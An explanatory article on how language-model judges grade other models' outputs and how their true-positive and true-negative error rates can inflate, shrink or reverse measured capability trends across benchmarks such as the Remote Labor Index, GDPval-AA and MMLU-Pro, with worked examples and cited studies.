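# Do language-model judges understate or overstate progress in AI capability?

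## How language-model judges produce capability scores

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt, such as an answer, a proof, a legal memo or working software. Researchers measure what these models can do using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. A computer can apply some of these rules mechanically, for example by checking a multiple-choice answer against the correct letter or running a piece of software against a list of tests. For many other tasks, a person or another model has to judge the quality of the work. Researchers increasingly use a language-model judge for this, which is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models.

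Published measures of AI progress now rely heavily on language-model judges. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describes an index built from nine evaluations. In version 5.0.1, from November 2026, five of the nine use a judge, and together they make up 60% of the index. One of the five, a coding benchmark, also uses ordinary software tests. When the index rises from one model to the next, some of the rise may therefore come from the judge rather than the models. The models may also have improved by more than the index shows.

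### Why anyone uses a judge

Before language-model judges, evaluators had to choose between experts and automatic metrics. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes experts as understanding the work but being expensive, hard to scale and not always consistent. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a text shares with a reference text. These counts are easy to compute and repeatable, but a good short story may share almost no words with the reference story. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, an article for software practitioners, adds that open-ended tasks have far too many acceptable answers to list. A person may need hours to read a book before grading a summary of it, while a model needs seconds. Huyen still advises running and checking the output instead of using a judge where possible.

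In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had people grade all the AI systems' work on 240 real freelance projects, including 3D models, architectural plans and advertising videos, because they thought no automated grader could evaluate it. Evaluators compare the AI's files with those of the professional who originally did the job and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. Three evaluators vote on each project, with 94.4% agreement, according to Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Scale Labs also acknowledges there that the procedure is slow and expensive, which makes it hard to test new systems often.

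Huyen cites an early result, from 2023, in which GPT-4 as a judge agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) that such comparisons prove less than they seem to, because researchers collect the human verdicts so inconsistently. Their example is SummEval, a standard set of human-graded news summaries. Papers that tested judges on it gave them different definitions of "fluency", or none, and replaced the original five-point scale with scales of three or a hundred points.

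### Four judging formats

A judge's most constrained task is checking an answer against an answer key, as in HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult academic questions. The judge receives the question, the model's response and the correct answer, extracts the response's final answer, and decides whether it matches the correct one. Its instructions include the words "do not attempt to solve the problem". A judge can follow its instructions and still mark a correct answer wrong. For a mathematics contest that it has since retired, Artificial Analysis used a prompt under which 1.5 matches 3/2, but 649 does not match 3245/5. Both pairs are equal, but the prompt allows only trivial simplification.

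Without an answer key, the judge has to decide for itself whether an answer is correct. In a template that Gu and colleagues reproduce, the judge receives a news article and one sentence from a summary, and answers yes or no to whether the article supports the sentence. If the article reports that profits fell in two quarters out of four and the summary states that profits fell by half, the judge should answer no. Judging a long mathematical proof uses the same format but is much harder, because the judge has to follow every step. Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal tasks, splits part of this work between two judges. The first lists statements in a memo that appear to contradict the case documents or to have no basis in them, and the second re-examines each statement and upholds or dismisses the objection.

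In a pairwise comparison, the judge decides which of two answers is better, not whether either is correct. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses this format for tasks from 44 occupations. In one task, the model takes the role of a touring band's audio technician and must draw a one-page stage plot showing every amplifier, microphone and monitor. The judge sees two models' plots, labeled A and B, and picks the better one, which could still be useless to a stagehand. For each comparison, the company selects the judge from a panel of three models by different developers. Some pairwise designs also let the judge declare a tie.

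A judge using a rubric marks each criterion on a weighted list as met or unmet. Physicians wrote such a list for each of the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice. A rubric of this kind might award points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance and deduct points for a wrong dose. The judge only has to make a series of small decisions, and much of the expertise is in the list. But the list can omit important criteria. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics for the Remote Labor Index and dropped them because design work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

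Some benchmarks combine pass-or-fail grading with pairwise comparisons. In AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, judges mark pass-or-fail criteria for whether the model used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. Artificial Analysis then adds pairwise comparisons for depth of analysis and presentation.

### From verdicts to a curve

A single verdict is little evidence of a model's capability, so evaluators combine many verdicts into a score. In the first two formats, that score is accuracy, the share of answers the judge accepted. If a judge accepts 412 of 1,000 answers, the model's measured score is 41.2%. The true score is the share of answers that are actually correct or acceptable, which evaluators can't observe directly without a better grader.

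Pairwise verdicts give a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins, usually with a tie as half a win. Since a win rate depends on the opponents, most leaderboards convert it into an Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. On the scale that Mazeika and colleagues use, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings mean an even chance, a lead of 100 points means about 64%, and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one. Only differences count, so somebody has to pin the scale to a fixed point. The Remote Labor Index sets the human professionals at 1,000. GDPval-AA sets one particular model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600.

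Benchmarks turn rubric marks into scores in different ways. HealthBench divides the points earned by the points available, while GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long documents, counts an attempt only if it meets every criterion. A model that met nine out of ten criteria on every task would score 90% by averaging and zero by the stricter rule. Strict rules also magnify small judging errors. The legal rubrics in Harvey LAB-AA have a median of 55 criteria. If a memo had to meet all 55, a judge that wrongly failed 1% of met criteria, independently of one another, would pass a flawless one only about 58% of the time.

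Ordering the scores by the models' release dates, or by the training steps at which developers saved successive versions of one model, produces a capability trend. The GDPval-AA page includes such a chart. On its leaderboard, Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, scores 1730, and Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, scores 1866. People who use these charts to judge how fast AI is progressing care mostly about differences like this 136-point gain.

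### Level, ranking and trend

A judge can be wrong about the level of one model's score, the ranking of several models, or the trend, meaning the size of the change from one model to the next. It can easily be wrong about one of these and right about another. Suppose an older model has a true score of 40% and a newer one 60%, so the real gain is 20 points.

| Judge's error, older / newer | Measured score, older | Measured score, newer | Measured gain | Outcome |
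|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 / +10 | 50 | 70 | 20 | Both levels wrong, trend right |
| +10 / +20 | 50 | 80 | 30 | Trend overstated |
| +10 / 0 | 50 | 60 | 10 | Trend understated |
| −20 / −5 | 20 | 55 | 35 | Trend overstated, both levels too low |
| +15 / −10 | 55 | 50 | −5 | Ranking reversed |

In the first row the judge is ten points too generous to everybody. Anyone who wants to know whether the newer model is good enough to use gets a wrong answer, and anyone who wants to know how much models have improved gets the right one. To overstate a trend is to show a larger improvement between two models than really occurred, and to understate it is to show a smaller one. Neither word refers to whether a judge is lenient or harsh. The judge in the fourth row is harsh to both models and still overstates the trend, because it is harsher to the older one. (The constant ten points is a convenience.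 A real judge errs on single answers, at one rate for correct ones and another for wrong ones, so its error in the score moves as the mix of answers changes.)

Rankings are the most reliable of the three, and decent evidence suggests that judges often get them right. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that rankings from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy on tasks where the correct answers are known. This is reassuring for someone choosing between two models, but it is much weaker evidence about a trend, since the ranking is right in every row of the table except the last.

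A trend can also be misleading because the judge changed. Huyen points out that if an application scored 90% last month and 92% this month, the increase may come from a reworded judging prompt. Public benchmarks change judges too. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the graders of three evaluations, one of them a two-year-old version of GPT-4o, with GPT-5.6 Luna, and in September it updated the panels for its pairwise comparisons. Keeping an old judge also causes problems, because the models under test keep improving while the judge does not.

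### Two opposed worries

A judge weaker than the newest models may reject a correct argument that it cannot follow, or rate two answers as equal when one is far better. Huyen compares this to a student evaluating a teacher's solution, since most people can spot a mistake in a first grader's arithmetic but few can spot one in doctoral mathematics. Either kind of misjudgment lowers the strongest models' scores the most, so scores level off even as capability keeps rising. However, checking a solution can take less skill than finding it, and an answer key removes most of the difficulty.

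Judges may instead overstate progress by rewarding answers that only look better. Huyen cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 and Claude-1 preferred answers of about 100 words containing factual errors to correct answers of about 50 words. Judges may also favor text that resembles their own. If each generation of models writes longer, smoother and more confident answers, its scores will rise faster than its competence. Designers try to correct for this; HealthBench, for example, lowers its headline score by 2.99 percentage points for every 500 characters that a reply runs beyond 2,000. A bias toward longer answers distorts a trend only if newer models benefit from it more than older ones did; otherwise it cancels out, like the ten points in the first row of the table.

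The same judge may overstate progress in one comparison and understate it in another. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports an attempt to replace the human graders of the Remote Labor Index with a judge. The center tuned the judge on four earlier models until it passed about 3% of their projects, close to the human figure of 3.3%. It then applied the judge to two newer models. Human graders had accepted 6.25% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the judge accepted 17.9%. For Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the figures were 8.33% and 18.8%. The judge's ranking closely matched the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the judge overstated the gain from the earlier models to Opus 4.8. Human graders recorded a gain of about 5 percentage points, and the judge almost 16. Between the two newer models, the judge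 understated the difference, at 0.9 points against the human graders' 2.1, though the human difference amounts to only about five projects and could easily be chance.

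## How judge errors change the slope of a measured curve

The judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on the Remote Labor Index overstated one gain and understated another. Two error rates are enough to explain how a judge that passes or fails each answer can do both.

Suppose a model's true score is b. The judge accepts some share p of the model's correct answers, its true-positive rate. It rejects a share q of the wrong answers, its true-negative rate, and lets the other wrong answers through. The measured score M counts everything the judge accepts:

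M = pb + (1 − q)(1 − b).

If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, a judge with p = 0.9 and q = 0.7 accepts 540 of the correct answers and 120 of the 400 wrong ones, so the measured score is 66%. Subtracting the true score gives the level error:

M − b = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b.

The judge accepted 120 wrong answers and rejected 60 correct ones, so out of 1,000 answers it overstated the score by 60, or 6 points. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) calls this difference judge bias, and the notation here comes from that paper.

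A judge tends to overstate the scores of weak models and understate those of strong ones, because weak models produce more wrong answers that it can mistakenly accept and strong models produce more correct answers that it can mistakenly reject. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the error changes sign at a true score of (1 − q)/(2 − p − q). Here p is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and q is the share of wrong answers it rejects. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, the error changes sign at 75%. This judge would score a model at 60% if its true score were 50%, and at 87% if its true score were 95%, shrinking a real gap of 45 points to 27.

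### Constant error rates

Collecting the terms in b turns the formula into a straight line:

M = (1 − q) + (p + q − 1)b.

If the judge has the same p and q for an older and a newer model, the constant 1 − q drops out of the comparison. Writing Δ for the newer model's value minus the older one's,

ΔM = (p + q − 1)Δb.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes such a judge as a linear filter, meaning that the measured difference is always a fixed fraction of the real one. That fraction, p + q − 1, is Youden's J, a statistic long used to rate diagnostic tests. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. It is negative for a judge that is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one, and that judge's scores would fall as models improved.

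Since neither p nor q can exceed 1, neither can J. A judge with constant error rates can therefore only understate a trend, however lenient it is. Lee and colleagues mention the extreme case of a judge that accepts every answer. Such a judge gives every model a score of 100%, so the chart is flat even if the models improve.

Medical statisticians have known this for decades, because a questionnaire or blood test can misclassify patients just as a judge misclassifies answers. Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, reanalyze a trial of sildenafil (Viagra). Its questionnaire correctly identified 97% of men with normal erectile function and 88% of men without it. Based on the raw answers, 48% of the treated men and 14% of the placebo group had normal function after 12 weeks, a difference of 34 percentage points. The questionnaire's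 J is 0.85 (0.97 + 0.88 − 1), and dividing the difference by J raises the estimated effect to about 40 points.

A judge can get more verdicts right than another judge and still shrink a trend more. Collot and colleagues compare two judges that look for safety violations in a set of responses, 8.3% of which are violations. The first judge catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses. The second catches 57% and clears 92%. Because most responses are harmless, the second judge is right more often, 90% of the time against 85%. Yet it would shrink a real difference between two models to 49% of its size, while the first would shrink it to 61%.

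### Error rates that change from model to model

Constant rates require that the judge's verdict depend only on whether an answer is correct, and not on who wrote it or how. Lee and colleagues make this assumption for their main method, but they name length and style as factors that could break it. Over several generations of models it is a strong assumption, because newer models write differently and make different mistakes. Once p and q may differ between the two models, the measured gain becomes

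ΔM = (p̄ + q̄ − 1)Δb + b̄Δp − (1 − b̄)Δq,

where a bar means the average over the two models. This is exact for changes of any size.

- (p̄ + q̄ − 1)Δb is the real improvement, shrunk in the same way as before.
- b̄Δp is the effect of the judge accepting a larger share of the newer model's correct answers. It raises the measured gain even though the judge is becoming more accurate.
- −(1 − b̄)Δq is the effect of a change in how many wrong answers the judge catches. If it catches fewer of the newer model's, Δq is negative and the measured gain rises.

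When the real gain is positive, the judge overstates it if

b̄Δp − (1 − b̄)Δq > (2 − p̄ − q̄)Δb.

The right-hand side is the part of the real gain that the judge's average error rates would hide. A judge overstates progress only if it is more lenient toward the newer model than toward the older one by more than that amount, whether the extra leniency applies to correct answers or wrong ones.

The effect of each kind of generosity depends on the average true score. On a benchmark that models mostly fail, such as the Remote Labor Index, almost all answers are wrong, so even a small fall in q raises the measured score a lot. The index's experimental judge passed about 3% of the earlier systems' projects, so it wrongly passed at most about 3% of their unacceptable ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.25%, so it must have passed at least 12% of the projects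 they rejected. If the human verdicts are correct, q fell from at least 97% to at most 88%, which accounts for at least about 9 of the 15 points by which the measured score rose.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured both error rates separately for two models of similar strength, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The judge saw a model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and had to decide whether it led to the correct answer.

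On biology, Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but one judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. With Fiedler's estimates in the formula, the real difference contributes about +1 point, the gap in p about −18 and the gap in q about +1. The total of −16 differs from the measured −12.7 because Fiedler estimated the error rates on a separate third of the questions. Part of the gap in p may also be legitimate. If Gemma often reached the right letter by unsound reasoning, the judge was following its instructions when it rejected those answers.

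On engineering, the same judge measured Gemma's lead as 9.3 points when the real lead was 1.2. It rejected 80% of Qwen's wrong answers but only 64% of Gemma's. On law, it overstated both models' scores by about 39 points, so the measured lead of 2.5 points was close to the real lead of 2.6. Fiedler attributes such matches to luck. These results show that one judge's error rates can differ enough between two models to hide, exaggerate or reverse a real difference between them. Because neither model is a successor to the other, the results don't show whether error rates usually rise or fall as models improve.

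### A worked example

Suppose a model's true score rises from 0.40 to 0.70, and the same judge grades both versions. The judge accepts 85% of correct answers (p = 0.85) and rejects 68% of incorrect ones (q = 0.68). The measured score rises from 0.85 × 0.40 + 0.32 × 0.60 = 0.53 to 0.85 × 0.70 + 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.69, so the measured gain is 16 points when the true gain is 30.

Now suppose that the newer version's answers are more convincing, whether right or wrong, so that its p rises to 0.95 and its q falls to 0.17. The judge then accepts 83% of its wrong answers. Its measured score is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.83 × 0.30 = 0.91, and the measured gain is 38 points. About 10 of these points come from the real improvement, between 5 and 6 from the higher p, and 23 from the lower q. With the same rise in p, the judge would overstate the gain at any q below about 0.44 for the newer version.

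Finally, suppose the true score rises from 0.90 to 0.97, with p = 0.97 and q = 0.17 for both versions. The measured score rises from 0.956 to 0.966, a gain of one point instead of seven. On a test of 1,000 questions, the ordinary sampling error in such a difference is also about one point, so the improvement could easily go unnoticed.

| Comparison | True score | p | q | Measured score | Real gain | Measured gain |
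|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-range, constant error rates | 0.40 → 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.53 → 0.69 | 30 points | 16 points |
| Mid-range, changing error rates | 0.40 → 0.70 | 0.85 → 0.95 | 0.68 → 0.17 | 0.53 → 0.91 | 30 points | 38 points |
| Near the top, constant error rates | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.96 → 0.97 | 7 points | 1 point |

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the two values of q when one judge graded mathematics answers by a weaker and a stronger model. The true scores and the values of p are assumptions.

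One judge can thus overstate progress in the middle of the range and understate it near the top. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, states the general rule that the error in a measured difference equals the difference between the two level errors. In the example, the level error grows from 13 points to 21 as the true score rises from 0.40 to 0.70, so the judge overstates that gain by 8 points. But a model with a true score of 100% gives no wrong answers for the judge to accept, and its measured score can't exceed 100%. If models keep improving, a lenient judge's positive level error must therefore shrink to zero by the time they reach the top, and while it shrinks, the judge understates their progress.

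Suppose the numbers in the example belong to four successive models, graded by the judge with changing error rates. Their true scores are 40, 70, 90 and 97, and their measured scores are 53, 91, 96 and 97. The measured curve would show a large jump from the first model to the second and then a plateau, although almost half of the real progress came after the jump.

### A weak judge can reverse a ranking

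In the example, the judge accepted a larger share of the newer model's correct answers. A judge can also accept a smaller share, and Dorner and colleagues prove an extreme case of this. Suppose a judge answers a set of yes-or-no questions itself and marks a model's answer correct if it matches its own. If every model under test gets right everything the judge gets right, and more besides, then better models receive lower measured scores.

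The proof has three cases. When the judge is right, the model is also right, so their answers match and the model correctly gets a point. When both are wrong, their answers also match, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, and the model gets a point it should not. When the judge is wrong and the model is right, their answers differ and the model is wrongly denied a point. A better model differs from a worse one only in having more questions in the third case and fewer in the second, so each additional correct answer lowers its score by one point.

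With 100 questions, of which the judge answers 80 correctly, three such models might fare as follows.

| Model | Both right (accepted) | Both wrong (accepted) | Only the model right (rejected) | True score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 15 | 5 | 85 | 95 |
| B | 80 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| C | 80 | 5 | 15 | 95 | 85 |

The measured score is the judge's accuracy plus the model's error rate. The judge accepts every wrong answer, so the error rate q is zero throughout, while the error rate p falls from 94% for model A to 84% for model C.

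Real models are not strictly better than their judges, though Dorner and colleagues cite earlier research in which better classifiers came close to being so. They also tested the idea on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test with four options per question. They used answers from GPT-4, which is 84% accurate, as the key to score Claude Sonnet and a series of hypothetical improved versions, made by correcting some of Claude's mistakes. The scores ranked these models badly out of order. In a more realistic test, they scored the ten best models of July 2024 against answers from Llama-3-70B, which is 79% accurate. The resulting ranking was heavily scrambled but not fully reversed.

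The effect is weaker with four options, because the judge and the model can choose different wrong answers, in which case the judge correctly rejects the model's answer. Suppose a strictly better model, with true accuracy b, gives the judge's own wrong answer to a share c of the questions that both miss. Its measured score is then the judge's accuracy plus c(1 − b), which falls by c points for every point of real progress. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on MMLU and found that pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both missed, compared with 33% expected by chance. They also used several models as judges in this way. Each judge inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself and deflated the scores of more accurate ones, which flattens the measured curve but doesn't necessarily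 reverse its slope.

All of these results concern judges that answer the question themselves and check whether the model's answer matches their own. A judge that reads the model's reasoning may recognize a correct answer that it could not have found itself, and then the proof doesn't apply. Remeli and Hardt's more reassuring evidence on rankings comes from judges that compare two models' answers directly.

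### High agreement does not fix the direction of the error

People who defend a judge usually report how often it agrees with experts, but that rate does not establish that the judge ranks models correctly. In the table of models A, B and C, the judge is right on exactly 80 of 100 answers for every model, yet it ranks the models in reverse order. Dorner and colleagues show that much higher agreement reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it. If a judge is right on a share r of a model's answers, the level error can be as large as 1 − r in either direction for most true scores.

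A judge's agreement rate counts all mistakes the same, whether they raise or lower a model's score. Suppose a judge grades 95% of each model's answers correctly, and the true scores are 70% for an older model and 76% for a newer one. If the judge errs only by accepting wrong answers from the older model and rejecting correct answers from the newer one, the measured scores are 75% and 71%. If the mistakes run the other way, the scores are 65% and 81%. A real gain of 6 points can therefore look like anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 16.

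A judge's agreement rate r alone guarantees the right ranking of two models only when their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). Leading models often differ by a few percentage points, so Dorner and colleagues conclude that a judge would need more than 99% agreement on every model to guarantee the right ranking. This assumes the worst case, in which the judge's mistakes all raise one model's score and all lower the other's, which is unlikely when the models are similar. Even then, a judge with 95% agreement on both models can misstate a gain by at most 10 points, so a measured gain of 50 points must be mostly real.

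Agreement can rise even as a judge becomes less useful. For the four models above, the judge's verdicts are correct 75%, 72%, 89% and 95% of the time. The judge accepts 83% of the wrong answers from each of the last three models, but the later models give so few wrong answers that these errors barely lower its overall agreement.

Crayton measured how often six language models made unsupported claims about invented cities, films and scientists after different follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer agreed with a reference rater on 92.4% of 288 responses, but its rate of unsupported claims was almost 15 points higher than the rater's under one prompt and 4 points lower under another. In a separate set of 300 matched cases, a prompt expressing certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims over a neutral prompt by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to the reference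 rater, a rise that could be chance. Some of the variation in the first set could also be chance, since it had only 48 responses per prompt, and the reference rater was itself a language model. The same arithmetic applies when comparing two models instead of two prompts.

### What two error rates leave out

The formula for M applies only when every answer is either correct or wrong, so it does not cover partial credit. Win rates from pairwise comparisons need a different formula. The formula for M also uses a single p and a single q for all of a model's answers, although some questions are much harder to judge than others. Zhou and colleagues found that judges accept a larger share of correct answers on easy problems than on hard ones.

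A judge that rejects more correct answers to hard questions can understate progress, because better models solve more of those questions. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. The judge accepts 95% of correct answers to the easy questions and 60% of correct answers to the hard ones, and it rejects 68% of wrong answers to either. An older model solves 80% of the easy questions and none of the hard ones, for a true score of 40%. A newer model solves the same share of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones, for a true score of 70%. The measured score rises only from 57% to 66%. The judge treats each question as it did before, but p, the share of correct answers it accepts over the whole test, falls from 0.95 to 0.80 because the newer model's correct answers include hard questions.

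The rule that a judge with constant error rates can only understate progress can fail when the judge grades some questions better than others. Suppose a new model gains 10 points on the half of a test that the judge grades well (J = 0.9) and loses 5 points on the half it grades badly (J = 0.2). The true score rises by 2.5 points, but the measured score rises by 4 because it reflects most of the gain and little of the loss. The rule still holds if the new model is at least as good as the old one on every group of questions.

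One remedy is to estimate error rates separately for different groups of answers. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, group answers by how confident the judge is. They combine many judge verdicts with a small number of human ones, and in their tests the grouping cut the mean squared error of the estimated score by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. Grouping is still a coarse approximation, since answers in the same group can differ in difficulty, length or style. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) lists error rates that vary between answers as an open problem.

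## Judging correctness without an answer key

A judge without an answer key often solves the problem and compares its answer with the model's. Zhou and colleagues saw this in their judges' written reasoning, although they had told the judges to look for mistakes and had not mentioned solving the problem.

A judge that solves the problem itself can reject a correct answer because its own solution is wrong. For example, the question might be how many integers have a square below 20. The correct answer is nine, because every integer from −4 to 4 qualifies, but a judge that overlooks the negative numbers will get five and reject it. As problems get harder, the judge's own solutions will be wrong more often, so p, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, should fall.

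Now suppose the model, this time, leaves out the negative numbers. It squares 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, stops because 5 squared is 25, and answers five. All of these squares are right, so a judge that follows the solution line by line finds no error, and nothing in the text points to the missing numbers. A weaker model might have included the negative numbers but written that 4 squared is 24, which almost any judge would catch. As models improve, they make fewer arithmetic errors, and a larger share of their remaining errors occurs within coherent reasoning. So q, the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, should fall as the models under test get stronger.

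### Hard problems and strong models

Zhou and colleagues tested both predictions on GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model solved problems and judged solutions from all 15 models. The roughly 4,400 problems came from 12 benchmarks of mathematics, academic knowledge and logical reasoning, and had known answers that the researchers hid from the judges. Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and the judges graded eight of those attempts, chosen so that half were correct where possible.

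The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the share of attempts that failed, averaged over the models. p rose steadily from the hardest quarter of the problems to the easiest in all three subjects, while q showed no clear trend. To find out why judges reject correct answers to hard problems, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's reasoning in such cases. It found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. Faulty solutions are therefore an important cause, but the rest of the rejections had some other cause or contained a mistake that GPT-4.1-mini missed.

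The solver's strength mainly affected q. For a fair comparison, the researchers measured q only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. On mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. That solver's errors may have been harder for this judge to detect because both models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. But q fell as solvers got stronger for nearly all the judges and in all three subjects. Meanwhile p, which was mostly above 0.7 to begin with, rose slightly and approached 1 for the strongest solvers.

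GPT-4.1-mini also checked almost 99,000 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing conclusions. These surface errors were rarer in stronger solvers' wrong answers, which fits the idea that strong models' errors are harder to spot. Mistakes in the answer keys could also explain part of the fall in q. If a key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong, and strong models will give such answers more often than weak ones. When a judge rightly accepts one, the experiment records a missed error.

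Reading a solution can evidently persuade a judge to accept an answer different from its own, whether or not that answer is right. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) sorted the verdicts of 11 judges by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself. Most judges assessed correct answers well even when they had failed the question, and assessed wrong answers less well even when they had solved it. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the share of answers each judge accepted exceeded the share that were correct by 11 to 22 percentage points. All the answers came from three fairly weak models, so the result does not show how leniency changes as models improve.

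Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own answer as a reference. The correlation between skill at judging and skill at solving rose by 0.35 on average. This makes it easier to choose a good judge, but it also makes the judge more like the kind that Dorner and colleagues proved can rank better models below worse ones.

The models that Zhou and colleagues tested are old and mostly small by the standards of late 2026. But the researchers repeated the main tests with a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and with two reasoning models, which write out a long deliberation before giving a verdict. In both checks, p again fell on harder problems and q fell with stronger solvers. The reasoning models, unlike the ordinary judges, were also better at catching errors on easy problems than on hard ones.

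### Fixed problems and ever harder problems

On a fixed set of problems, both effects of solver strength raise the measured gain. In the previous section's worked example, which combined the two values of q for Qwen2.5-72B with a rise in p, a real gain of 30 points appeared as 38. The fall in q adds little to the measured gain once errors become rare.

The rise in p is less certain on an ordinary benchmark. Zhou and colleagues measured p only on problems that every model had solved at least once, which leaves out the hard problems that only strong models solve. Including those problems can lower p for the newer model and understate its gain, as in the earlier example of easy and hard questions.

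On hard problems, a judge can miss most of a real improvement. Zhou and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of p and q. Youden's J is twice that average minus 1. On mathematics problems that models solved in 10% to 30% of attempts, balanced accuracy leveled off at around 0.65, even for the judges that were best at solving such problems. That gives a J of about 0.3, so a judge with constant error rates would show 3 points of a real 10-point gain. On problems that models solved about half the time, the best judges reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.75. That gives a J of about 0.5, which would show 5 of the 10 points.

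Some judges did worse than chance on hard logical reasoning questions, many of which offer only three or four options. Zhou and colleagues explain this with the example of a judge that always picks a wrong option and checks whether the model's answer matches. This judge rejects every correct answer, so p is 0. With three options, two are wrong, so the judge accepts a wrong answer half the time and q is 0.5. J is then −0.5, and if a model improved by 10 points, its measured score would fall by 5.

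Benchmark designers replace problems with harder ones when models start to solve nearly all of them. Suppose an older model solves half of an old test, and a newer model solves half of its harder replacement. The judge now rejects more correct answers because the problems are harder, and it accepts more wrong ones because the newer model's errors are harder to spot. The measured score falls if p, the share of correct answers the judge accepts, has dropped more than q, the share of wrong answers it rejects, and rises if q has dropped more. If the newer model fails most of the new test, a drop in q changes the measured score more than an equal drop in p.

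Zhou and colleagues found that a stronger judge helped little where it was most needed. GPT-4o was only slightly better than the small Qwen2.5-7B at judging the hardest problems and the strongest solvers' answers. On logical reasoning, both judges rejected fewer than half of the strongest solver's wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of them than GPT-4o did. Being able to solve a problem also did not guarantee good judging. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost everything, yet their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 0.1.

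### Judges trained on older models' answers

Some developers make a judge by fine-tuning a general model, or training it further on examples of good verdicts. Those examples contain answers from models available at the time, so the judge may do worse on answers from later models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using olympiad-style mathematics problems. They divided nine models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. Most of the strong models were also newer. The judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer to the same problem, both from the same model, and had to pick the correct one. It earned credit only if it chose correctly when shown the answers in both orders, so random guessing would succeed about 25% of the time.

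The researchers fine-tuned three models in three ways each, using the weak group's answers, to produce nine judges. All nine were less accurate on the strong group's answers than on new answers from the weak group, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The largest drop was from 71.4% to 65.2%, for a version of Mistral-24B.

Outdated training is only part of the explanation. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (2025), the three models already did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on the strong group's answers before any fine-tuning. The strong group's problems may also have been harder, because the test included only problems that the solver had answered both correctly and incorrectly. This excluded the easy problems that a strong model always gets right.

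But strong models' answers are not always harder to judge. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the judges on the strong group's answers instead, all nine became more accurate on that group, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and eight judged it more accurately than the weak group. A developer who retrains a judge for each generation of models can therefore recover much of the lost accuracy. To keep the scores comparable, the developer must also use the retrained judge to regrade the older models' answers.

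The fine-tuned judges were also less accurate on problems that had not appeared in their training than on new answers to familiar problems. This gap appeared in 17 of 18 comparisons and was as large as 10.2 points. Such a judge would therefore become less accurate as a benchmark added new problems, even if the models being tested stayed the same.

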